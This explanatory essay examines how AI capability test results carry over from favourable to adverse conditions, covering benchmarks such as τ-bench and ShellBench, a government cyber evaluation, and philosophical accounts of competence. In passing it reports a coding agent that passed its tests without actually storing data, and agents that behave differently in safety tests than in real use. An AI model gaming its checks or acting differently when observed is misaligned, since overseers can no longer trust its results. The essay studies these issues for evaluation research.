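# Generalising AI capability evaluations from favourable to adverse conditions

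## What is being claimed when a system is judged capable?

A capability evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can and cannot do. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to decide whether it could take over some of their work, as Carro, Mester and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Evaluators often test under favourable conditions, which raise the system's chance of success, such as clear tasks, good tools, many attempts and no opponent. People then use the system under adverse conditions, which lower that chance. They give it vague requests and small budgets, and some try to make it fail. How far success under favourable conditions supports a claim about adverse ones depends partly on statistics and partly on what the claim is.

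Customer service is a well-measured case. τ-bench is a widely used test for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools as well as write text. The agent handles airline and shop requests while a second language model plays the customer. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* compares two versions of a task about returning an air purifier. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave its name and ZIP code in a full sentence and finished in three turns. A person playing the same customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", did not know which order the purifier was in, and needed eight turns.

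Both exchanges come from an experiment that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2) and the 165 tasks fixed and changed only the customer, using 451 people and then 31 language models. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a top score of 77.8%. The simulated customers volunteered everything at the start and rarely complained when the agent made mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

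Suppose a retailer has only the 77.8% and must decide what to expect when real customers, some angry and a few dishonest, start using the agent. It cannot simply subtract fourteen points, because that gap comes from one agent and from mostly English-speaking Americans acting out a role. Four simulators built to imitate users or human behaviour produced scores below the human one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions. The retailer does know that the agent often sorts out an order when the customer cooperates. Whether that amounts to "the agent can handle returns" depends on what "can" means.

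### Three claims behind one word

From here on, capability means what a system is able to do, and performance means what it did in a particular test under particular conditions. Evaluators observe only performance, and researchers differ on how to define capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats it as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts success across tasks. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as what the system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. The narrower definition is safer, but it is of little use to the retailer because the protocol did not include real customers. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction, and that calling a system fit for purpose means predicting how it will perform after the test. If he is right, most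 people who ask for a capability evaluation want to know about the hidden property, whether or not the test supports conclusions about it.

On either definition, the evaluator has to record the conditions. Carro and colleagues list the means of access, settings, tools, budget and hardware. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that a capability claim applies to only one testing configuration if it omits elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a system's best performance.

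Even when the conditions are recorded, saying that a system "can" do a task may mean any of three things. It may be a possibility claim, that the system succeeds in at least some conditions; a success-rate claim, that it usually succeeds in stated conditions; or a reliability claim, that people can depend on it in all the conditions that matter to them.

The numbers behind these claims can differ widely. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 everyday errands, such as finding a restaurant that suits a whole dinner party, each in a workspace full of messy files. Every model tried every errand three times at each setting. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one attempt in three 75.1% of the time, and all three 48.8% of the time. Across all pairings of a model with the software that runs it, the average rates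 were 44.4% for a single attempt, 61.2% for at least one pass in three, and 28.2% for three passes. So the average agent can do about three-fifths of the errands if one pass in three is enough, but fewer than three-tenths if all three attempts must pass. Even three passes do not establish that an agent is reliable, because all three attempts repeat the same request in the same workspace with the same settings.

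In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in several wordings with the same meaning and measured the share *A* of wordings it answered correctly. The chance of at least one success in *k* wordings is 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*, and the chance of success in all *k* is *A*^*k*, each averaged over the questions. With five wordings, a hypothetical model that answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none would score 50% on both measures. A second model with an even chance on every wording of every question would have the same average score, but it would succeed at least once in five about 97% of the time and all five times about 3% of the time.

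Real models show milder versions of this. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Faghih and colleagues found that about half changed order depending on whether a model had to succeed in one of five attempts or in all five. Rewording a prompt also tested reliability more severely than repeating it, lowering the rate of five successes in five by between 0.5 and 11.3 points in a smaller experiment with four models.

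A success rate also depends on the mix of test cases. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If it also succeeds in 1,000 added trials with the reward directly in front of it, its success rate rises to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. They also compare two self-driving cars with similar success rates. The first drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the second crashes occasionally in any weather, seemingly at random. The possibility claim is true of both cars, and the success-rate claim does not distinguish them. Only the first car has an identifiable range of conditions in which people can rely on it.

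Progress on one kind of claim need not bring progress on the others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In this report, reliability means succeeding consistently. They use the word more broadly, to include how well an agent's confidence matches its results, and deliberately keep it separate from success, so an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks on their measure of consistency.

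### How conditions become adverse

Awkward customers are one of several sources of difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) classifies robustness by what an agent must withstand: engineered attacks, infrastructure failures, and changes in its operating environment or instructions. This classification covers the agent's surroundings well but leaves out the difficulty of the task and the help the system gets.

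Task difficulty comes first because a hard task can defeat a system even when all other conditions are favourable. A task's difficulty is usually called its demand level, meaning how much of a given ability it requires, whoever attempts it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, each of which isolates particular skills. It also completed three of ten attempts at an attack on a simulated company network, which requires chaining 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours.

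A system may also get less help, in the form of poorer prompts and tools, a smaller budget or fewer attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on the network, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. Few users would pay for that many. In ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 48.9% at its highest. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in one agent program and 55.4% in another. But Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.1 points lower at high effort than at low, so more help does not always improve results.

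Adverse conditions also include degraded or unfamiliar inputs. Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or return errors, changed the order of data fields, and reworded the instructions. They score robustness as the success rate under these disturbances divided by the normal success rate, so a higher score doesn't always mean a higher success rate in bad conditions. An agent that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8 and one that drops from 40% to 36% scores 0.9, although the first agent still succeeds twice as often as the second.

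Untrained users are listed separately because the tester is usually an expert. In the τ-bench experiment, 29% of the human turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and people often left out details the agent needed. The same issue arises with hacking, the subject of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, because a specialist and a beginner may get very different results from the same agent.

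The last entry is an opponent who reacts. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* explains that robots that learn to walk in simulation can walk in reality because the floor doesn't respond to them, while robots that learn to hammer in simulation often can't hammer in reality because the hammer shifts in their hand. A human adversary is even harder to simulate, since he can study the system and pick whatever it handles worst. Some ShellBench workspaces contain phishing emails, but these are bad inputs rather than a reacting opponent, because they are the same for every agent on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study. RAND argues that tests of hacking ability now probably need live defenders who can detect and counter an intrusion, which makes the tests far more complex and expensive.

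Test conditions are not always more favourable than real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the tests. One likely reason is that the models misjudged the tests' purpose, since giving them a wrong objective lowered their scores and giving them the right one raised them.

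Conditions can also be favourable when success is unwelcome. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Those conditions favoured the attacking model, but they would be dangerous for a company with a network like that. AISI concluded that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

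### Four outcomes, and what it means for one to weigh more

Once an evaluator has settled the claim and the conditions, a judgement of capability has four possible outcomes.

| | The system can do it | The system cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement: it can** | Correct positive | False positive |
| **Judgement: it cannot** | False negative | Correct negative |

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the story of a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The new version had stopped storing data, but it passed its tests because the test data followed a pattern from which it could calculate each expected answer. Concluding from those tests that the database could store and return users' data would be a false positive. AISI's other network, which simulates an industrial plant, shows the risk of a false negative. Mythos Preview failed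 to complete this network, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

The table classifies judgements, which go beyond test results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a single pass or failure does not establish whether a system has a capacity. Sometimes the scoring is at fault. People who had dealt with the τ-bench agent judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that it had passed. In the ShellBench restaurant errand, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mostly because the answers failed to name the files behind the choice. For a user who only needs the right restaurant, most of those fails would be poor grounds for a negative judgement.

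The same judgement can also be right or wrong depending on what it is taken to claim. Suppose an agent completes an errand once in three attempts. Judging it capable is a true positive if the claim is that it can succeed, but a false positive if the claim is that it succeeds reliably.

People who think correct positives should weigh more than correct negatives may mean that a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence as how many times more probable a test result is if the system has the capability than if it lacks it. Nobody takes over a 32-step network by luck, whereas an attempt can fail for many reasons that have little to do with ability. But the database shows that a system can also pass a test without the capability, so whether a pass is stronger evidence than a fail depends on the test.

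Or they may mean that the judge deserves more credit for a correct positive. Credit goes to a person or institution for a record of judgements, and it should depend on how hard those judgements were. It must also account for mistakes, because a judge who says "it can" about every system and every task will get every possible correct positive.

The remaining sense concerns influence on a decision, which depends on how bad each mistake would be. The owner of a poorly defended network has reason to fix it if there is a modest chance that a model can break in, even if the evidence is thin and comes from a judge with a mediocre record. A retailer about to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised may have excellent evidence, from a judge who is always right, that the agent can process a return. The retailer may still sensibly wait, because it needs to know how often the agent issues refunds when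 it should not.

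## Is a capability still there when conditions prevent its use?

Suppose a taxi firm buys a system that takes bookings by phone. It gets the pickup address right 96 times in 100 when callers ring from a quiet room, but only 30 times in 100 when they ring from beside a busy road. The salesman says the system can take down addresses, but the dispatcher, who handles the roadside calls, says it can't. They agree on the figures but disagree about whether the system has the ability everywhere or only in conditions where it works. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued over the same question about people.

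### Knowing something and showing it

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the constrained use of that knowledge in actual speech. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" or gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. The speaker knows the grammar but has a limited memory and wandering attention. Someone who speaks only English and can't understand Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

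Researchers can often tell whether a capability is absent or just can't be used by removing the constraint and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects floated without support, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

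Firestone wants researchers to treat machines in the same way, and one of his cases resembles the booking system. Image-recognition networks trained on clean pictures do far worse than people on noisy ones. He suggests that the cause may be superficial: the networks detect fine detail that human eyes blur, learn to rely on it, and fail when noise destroys it. When researchers gave networks a humanlike fovea (the sharp centre of human vision), they handled distorted images better. But changing the front end produces a different network, so its success is weak evidence that the original already had the competence. Other failures look deeper. Nine networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and Firestone found no difference in constraints that would explain it.

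The taxi firm could use Firestone's method to find out whether its system knows the street names. If the system got the addresses right after engineers filtered out the traffic noise, it evidently does. The dispatcher would still get 70 wrong addresses in every 100 roadside calls. Firestone wants to remove superficial causes of failure because he is comparing minds, but the taxi firm has to use its system with those causes present.

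"Knowledge" is also an awkward word for what a machine has. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) instead use "competence", which they define as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. If a quiet room counts as ideal, the booking system is competent, but by definition this implies nothing about how it performs at the roadside. They stress that performance can be better or worse than competence would suggest, since a student can pass by cheating or fail through nerves. In their view, people who study language models doubt the successes but accept the failures as evidence that competence is missing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a cruder habit of treating good performance as sufficient for competence and bad performance as proof of its absence. Both habits give failures too much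 weight as evidence that a capability is absent.

### Kevin and the vases

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed account of what it means for a language model to be able to do something. They distinguish a general ability ("Jian can hit a home run") from an ability in a particular situation ("Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch"), and start with the general kind.

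Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose the vases, decide what counts as a right answer, and set the background conditions, such as the lighting, the time allowed and whether Kevin may pick the vases up. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat the prompt, the way software splits text into tokens, and the procedure for choosing each next token as background conditions.

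The simplest test, handing Kevin one vase and seeing whether he is right, is a bad one for three reasons. Harding and Sharadin draw from each reason a requirement that any account of capability should meet.

Kevin might succeed by luck, so they require **reliability**. To show why, they imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing any particular ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10^47. Because that chance isn't zero, UNIFORM would count as able to write any sonnet and prove any theorem if one success in some possible run were enough. An account of capability therefore has to require success across a range of cases.

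Kevin might also be distracted, or the room might be dark. He would still have his ability to judge porcelain, so an account of capability has to **separate competence from performance**. Language models are very sensitive to such conditions. Worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step often raise their scores, and "jailbreak" prompts get them to answer requests they would normally refuse, all without changing the network.

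Finally, they require **non-coincidence**, because Kevin might be right for the wrong reason. He may have memorised which of these vases are fake, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Language models have done both. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to defeat those rules. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

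Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners tacitly accept what they call the "orthodox" analysis, on which a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it does the task reliably. This handles the dark room, because some background conditions include good lighting, and it rules out UNIFORM except in an extremely unlikely run of luck. But it also counts coincidental successes as capabilities. Suppose the prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gets the sum right without adding. If a tester wrote the answer into every prompt like this, a model that could only copy would count as able to add, translate and diagnose diseases.

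On their own analysis, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds *if it tries*. They use "trying" in a minimal sense. An output counts as an attempt at addition if being aimed at addition explains it better than any alternative. Evaluators can check this by altering the input. If they change 23 to 24, the output should change. If they reword the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34", the output should stay the same. A model that is obeying an order to output 57 fails the first check, and one that is picking random numbers between 50 and 60 fails the second. An attempt can still be wrong. After checking many outputs under several sets of conditions, the evaluators discard the non-attempts and call the model able if it reliably succeeds on the rest in at least one set of conditions.

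Harding and Sharadin admit that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no harmless change. Nobody knows how much rewording it takes to be sure that a model isn't reciting a memorised answer. And if two capabilities always produce the same outputs, altering the inputs won't separate them.

The condition "if it tried" also causes a problem. Suppose developers train a model so thoroughly that it never attempts hate speech, whatever anyone types. Most people would say that it can no longer produce any, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin could adopt a fix from work on human abilities, which requires that some action actually open to the model would lead to success. They suggest that an action is open to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to write the words that carry it out.

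Noise exposes a different weakness in Harding and Sharadin's method. A passing lorry doesn't change the address the caller wants, so in their terms it is an irrelevant change. If the booking system writes down a different street each time a different lorry passes, its answers fail the check and the evaluators discard them as non-attempts. Suppose that in 100 roadside calls, the system is consistently right on 30, consistently wrong on 10, and gives a different wrong answer each time on 60. After the discards, it scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. Harding and Sharadin warn that a verdict is less trustworthy when few attempts remain. Anyone using their method in adverse conditions should publish the number of discards next to the score, since most of the failures may be among them.

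### Masked or missing

Even without that problem, the general ability would not settle the dispatcher's complaint. A general ability requires the system to reliably succeed, when it tries, in at least one set of conditions. The dispatcher wants to know whether it does so at the roadside. The booking system meets the general requirement in a quiet room but fails at the roadside, so the salesman and the dispatcher can both be right.

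Harding and Sharadin describe "deployment-specific" abilities, which suit claims like the dispatcher's. To test for one, the evaluator draws test cases from the requests the system will receive in use and holds fixed whatever its users can't change, which in a chat application is usually everything except the prompt. To check whether the system is trying, the evaluator makes only changes that could occur in practice. Someone can have a specific ability without the general one. For example, Kevin could make a living at an auction house that handles only vases he has memorised.

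Harding and Sharadin's reverse case is a content filter, a separate program that screens a model's output before users see it. Suppose the filter stops every harmful answer of some kind. The model and filter together can't produce such an answer, but the model alone still can. Philosophers say the filter *masks* the ability. Harding and Sharadin compare the filter to thick bubble wrap around a vase. A person who can break vases can't break that one while it's wrapped.

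The filter masks a harmful answer that still exists, and anyone who removes the filter will get it. Traffic is different because the booking system may never arrive at the right address at the roadside. Many people can pick out an address through traffic, which suggests that doing so takes a further skill, and the system may not have it.

Harding and Sharadin's framework allows either description of the same recordings. If the evaluator treats noise as a background condition, like Kevin's lighting, the system can transcribe addresses but the noise interferes. If the evaluator defines the task as transcribing addresses spoken in traffic, the system can't do it unless some other prompt or setting makes it succeed. Harding and Sharadin advise defining the task by the conditions of use, which here supports the dispatcher's view.

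### Capability as a disposition

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) makes conditions part of a capability by treating it as a disposition, a stable feature that consists in what a thing *would* do in various circumstances. For example, a wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if someone hit it hard enough, even if nobody ever does.

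Researchers can describe a system's disposition to behave in a certain way by the probability *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), where *v* is the behaviour, *π* the relevant features of the situation and *θ* the hidden properties of the system. To measure the disposition, they keep the system the same, vary the situation and record how the probability changes. Some features of the situation are demands, which make the task harder or easier, and others are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to act. A capability is a disposition that varies with demands, while a propensity varies with incentives. For arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum involves. Measuring the capability gives the relationship between these demands and the probability of success, which researchers could summarise by, say, the largest number of steps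 at which the system usually succeeds.

On this account, the booking system keeps its capability at the roadside, much as a glass stays fragile in a padded box, but doing badly in traffic is part of that capability. The account also helps explain why success in a quiet room guarantees so little about performance elsewhere. Another system might match its 96% score in quiet rooms but score 85% beside the road. A test in a quiet room would not distinguish the two systems, although their capabilities differ.

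An average over mixed conditions would hide how the system performs in each, as with the two self-driving cars. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to dipping eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting its temperature as 62.5% because five of them reacted.

Voudouris and colleagues say that whether safety filters remove a capability depends on which system the evaluator is measuring. A trained network, the same network with safety filters, and a finished product with search tools are different systems with different dispositions, so a filtered product may lack a harmful capability that the network inside it still has. They don't think any one of these is always the right thing to measure, but they want evaluators to say which they chose. For safety, it may be worth measuring both the network and the filtered product,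 because someone who tries hard enough could get past the filters.

The main difficulty is that nobody yet has a good theory of which features of a situation matter. Voudouris and colleagues call this the central scientific challenge. For example, a quiet radio with someone talking on it might disrupt the booking system more than a loud engine, so measuring loudness alone may not be enough. Researchers also have to define the demands before they see the results. If they call a case "hard" because the system failed it, they learn nothing from finding that the system fails hard cases.

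Demands and incentives may also be hard to separate in practice. Suppose the booking system hangs up when it is unsure of an address. Traffic then makes the address harder to hear and also makes the system less likely to try writing it down. The booking log records only that no booking was made. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives a similar case, in which a system can find the most productive way to assign staff to tasks but makes worse choices because of a bias about age or gender. Counting successes would not reveal that the system's problem is a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

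### Whose conditions count?

Voudouris and colleagues don't say which part of the curve should decide whether a system is good enough to call capable. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has an answer, though he was thinking about people. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) lists the three parts into which Sosa divides a complete competence: the innermost competence (the *seat*), the person's overall internal state (the *shape*) and the external circumstances (the *situation*). A skilled driver who is drunk still has the seat but is in the wrong shape. If the driver is sober and alert but the road is dangerously icy, only the situation is wrong.

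*The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016) applies this to competitive archery. Archers have to shoot when their turn comes, even if the light is poor or they are tired. The booking system is in the same position because callers decide when and where to ring, but its testers can choose a quiet afternoon.

In a rough translation to AI, the seat would be the trained network, the shape would be its settings and instructions, and the situation would be the callers and the traffic. At the roadside, the booking system then has the seat of a competence but not the complete competence. The border between shape and situation is less clear for software than for drivers. A long conversation history, for example, affects a model's state but also comes from the user.

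Sosa thinks that only some shapes and situations matter to competence, and that what a community values helps to decide which. Nobody calls a driver incompetent for being unable to drive underwater, because nobody cares about driving underwater. This makes competence depend partly on other people's interests, which is odd for something that is supposed to belong to the driver, but it suits the taxi firm's problem well. Many of the firm's customers ring from the street, so the street is one of the situations that count, and the system isn't yet competent at taking the firm's bookings. A company that wanted to transcribe dictation in quiet offices could reasonably call the same system competent. But a seller can also choose the situations after seeing where the system does well, so a buyer should name the ones that matter before anyone runs a test.

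### The theory behind a score

This report has so far accepted the 96% and the 30% without question. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is never a direct measurement of capability. Evaluators infer capability from the score using a theory of what capability is, and most don't state that theory.

Usually it is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It says that an observed score *φ* is a true score *θ* plus an error *ε*:

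*φ* = *θ* + *ε*

The errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with ability. That is fair enough for a person who makes the odd careless slip. But the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context can all shift an AI system's results in a consistent direction. Jo and Wilson therefore suggest something more like this for each question *i*:

*φ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + *ε*ᵢ

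The added terms are the effects of the question's form *x*, the settings *h* and the context *c*. Repeating a test many times averages away *ε* but leaves the other terms unchanged. If the taxi firm made ten thousand test calls from quiet rooms, it would know the system's success rate there very precisely but would learn nothing about the effect of traffic.

Other theories split capability into separate skills. In one version, a system needs every skill a question calls for, though it may occasionally slip when it has them all or guess correctly when it doesn't. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results from seven open models on eight tasks. One theory could account for poor film recommendations only by lowering its estimates of the models' social reasoning. Another included world knowledge as a further skill and attributed much of the failure to that, so its estimates of social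 reasoning were markedly higher.

The choice would matter as much for the booking system. If transcribing addresses is a single skill, the system looks mediocre. If recognising speech and separating it from background noise are two skills, the system looks good at the first and poor at the second. The two-skill theory also explains why the success in quiet rooms didn't carry over, since those calls hardly tested the second skill.

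Jo and Wilson think none of the theories is strictly better than the others, and they don't say which is correct. Richer theories need stronger assumptions about which skills each question uses, and if those assumptions are wrong, the diagnosis is wrong too. They recommend repeating the analysis under other plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions change.

They also consider the view that evaluators should care mainly about predicting what happens in real use. They accept that real results are the final test, but think a stated theory makes it clearer what can and can't be predicted from a score. The taxi firm could reasonably skip the theory, send someone to stand beside a busy road with a phone, and count the correct bookings. But direct testing isn't always an option. As Voudouris and colleagues point out, nobody can ethically ask an AI system to design a working biological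 virus to find out whether it would succeed. Evaluators then have to test something safer and rely on a theory of how the two tasks are related.

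## In which direction does a test result carry over?

The simplest theory of how two tests are related is the ordering assumption, that making conditions harder never raises the chance of success. A driving examiner relies on it when she fails someone who can't stay in lane on an empty road, without testing him on an icy motorway.

Suppose a town council tries out an AI system that writes the minutes of its meetings, and a clerk accepts or rejects each set. Write *p*(*c*) for the chance that the clerk accepts the minutes when the meeting takes place in conditions *c*. The ordering assumption says that whenever conditions *d* are at least as hard as conditions *c*,

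*p*(*d*) ≤ *p*(*c*)

The council can learn the following from that one line if it meets in a quiet committee room or a noisy public hall. The percentages are true rates, not estimates from a few meetings.

| What the council knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The clerk accepts 80% from the noisy hall | At least 80% from the quiet room |
| The clerk accepts 10% from the quiet room | At most 10% from the noisy hall |
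| The clerk accepts 95% from the quiet room | Anything from 0% to 95% from the noisy hall |
| The clerk accepts 10% from the noisy hall | Anything from 10% to 100% from the quiet room |

A success rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate in easier conditions and an upper bound on the rate in harder ones. If a system always succeeds or always fails in given conditions, success carries over to easier conditions and failure to harder ones, so success in the quiet room alone implies nothing about the hall. A success rate implies very little more, since a rate of 95% in the quiet room rules out only higher rates in the hall. If simulated customers are easier than real ones, the retailer in the τ-bench example has an upper bound on the success rate with real customers but no lower bound.

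The ordering assumption can't be false when the harder task contains the easier one. A model that completes all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack has also completed the first ten, so no model can finish the whole attack more often than it finishes those ten steps. In most cases, though, the assumption is a claim about a particular system and may be wrong. For example, extra reasoning effort lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score on ShellBench, even though it ought to make the tasks easier.

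### The Sinatra inference

Political scientists often have to judge a theory by one or two events, because they can't rerun a war. In 1975 Harry Eckstein recommended choosing "crucial" cases. In a *least-likely* case, existing knowledge suggests that the theory will fail, and in a *most-likely* case, that it will succeed. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls the reasoning behind least-likely cases the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York: "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". Conversely, a theory that fails in a most-likely case will probably fail in other cases too.

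Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison presented the crisis as a most-likely case for the theory that a government acts as a single rational decision-maker. It was a least-likely case for two rival theories, one explaining decisions by organisational routines and the other by bargaining among officials. The evidence seemed to contradict many predictions of the first theory and to fit the other two, so scholars became more confident that the rivals applied widely. Evidence for the rivals from an ordinary budget decision would have changed few minds because it would have been expected.

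According to Levy, unsurprising results (success in a most-likely case, failure in a least-likely one) should shift confidence modestly. This is consistent with the point that success in easy conditions implies nothing about hard ones, because a result can be evidence for a conclusion without implying it. Suppose the council thinks its system is equally likely to work in neither place, in the quiet room only, or in both. The ordering assumption rules out a system that works only in the hall.

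- If the system works in the quiet room, the chance that it works in the hall rises from a third to a half.
- If it fails in the hall, the chance that it works in the quiet room falls from two-thirds to a half.
- If it works in the hall, the chance that it works in the quiet room rises from two-thirds to certainty.
- If it fails in the quiet room, the chance that it works in the hall falls from a third to zero.

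The first two results each move the council's estimate by a sixth, and the last two each move it by a third. The exact figures depend on the council's starting beliefs. The ordering assumption by itself is a reason to favour successes in hard conditions and failures in easy ones, but not to favour positive results over negative ones in general.

The reasoning so far treats the system as either working or not working, a simplification that critics of case studies also object to. Dowding argues that a single case can't test a theory in the ordinary sense, though it can add to a wider body of evidence, and that even crucial cases generally fail to show that a theory is false. Sekhon made a related criticism in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), arguing that methods going back to John Stuart Mill work only if an effect has a single possible cause, the cause always produces the effect, and researchers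 measure both without error.

Sekhon's main example is Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats help cause social revolutions. Barbara Geddes's evidence against Skocpol is compelling if the claim is that a threat is necessary or sufficient for a revolution. But Sekhon points out that the same data support the weaker claim that threats make revolutions more likely. To assess that claim, researchers have to compare how often revolutions happen with and without a threat, which takes more than one or two countries.

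A claim about an AI system's success rate is also a claim about probability. If the clerk accepts one set of minutes from the noisy hall, the council knows that the chance of success there is above zero. The ordering assumption implies that the chance in the quiet room is above zero too. This supports the claim that the system can succeed in the quiet room, but not a claim about how often it will. The council presumably wants to know how often, because that determines how many sets of minutes the clerk will have to rewrite.

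Evaluators have a large advantage over historians, who have only one Cuban missile crisis to study, because they can test many similar cases. The council, for example, can play the system recordings of many noisy meetings. Levy similarly notes that researchers doing statistical studies can pick a group of cases in which a theory is most or least likely to hold, and apply the same reasoning to the results.

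He also advises researchers to decide in advance what evidence would count against a theory and, if possible, to choose a case where rival explanations predict different results. One rival explanation for good minutes is that the system just rewords the agenda, so a noisy meeting that wandered far from its agenda would be a better test than one that stuck to it.

### Long meetings and noisy rooms

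The council's meetings probably differ in length as well as noise. Suppose it has tested the system only on one-hour meetings with some background noise, and the clerk accepted 80% of the minutes. One meeting is definitely at least as hard as another only if it is at least as long *and* at least as noisy. The single test result then gives these limits:

| | Quiet | Some noise | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
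| **10 minutes** | At least 80% | At least 80% | Unknown |
| **1 hour** | At least 80% | 80% (tested) | At most 80% |
| **3 hours** | Unknown | At most 80% | At most 80% |

The test sets no limit on performance in a ten-minute loud meeting, which is shorter but noisier than the tested one, or in a three-hour quiet meeting, which is longer but easier to hear. To rank either against the tested meeting, the council would need to know how much noise is as bad as an extra hour. That amount may differ between systems. One might mishear words in a loud room but cope with any length, while another might hear well but lose track of who proposed what after the first hour. No single scale of difficulty would rank the council's meetings correctly for both.

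More tests would narrow the gaps. If the clerk accepts 50% of the minutes from ten-minute loud meetings, then 50% is a ceiling for all longer loud meetings. If the clerk accepts 60% from three-hour quiet meetings, then 60% is a ceiling for all noisier three-hour meetings. The system's success rate in three-hour loud meetings is therefore at most 50%, but it could still be zero. Testing the other combinations in the table can only lower that ceiling, because they are all easier than three-hour loud meetings. To get a floor above zero, the council would have to test the system in long, loud meetings or know more about how length and noise affect it.

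The problem gets worse as conditions vary in more ways. The nine combinations in the table make 36 pairs, and the ordering assumption ranks 27 of them. But adverse conditions can involve harder tasks, less help, worse inputs, untrained users and active opponents. With three levels of each, there are 243 combinations, and the assumption ranks only about 26% of the pairs. For the other 74%, a result in one set of conditions gives neither a floor nor a ceiling for the result in the other.

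### Easy for people, hard for models

A model that solves a problem people find difficult may still fail at something a child could do. Ranking every task on one scale by how hard people find it can therefore lead someone to expect too much of a model.

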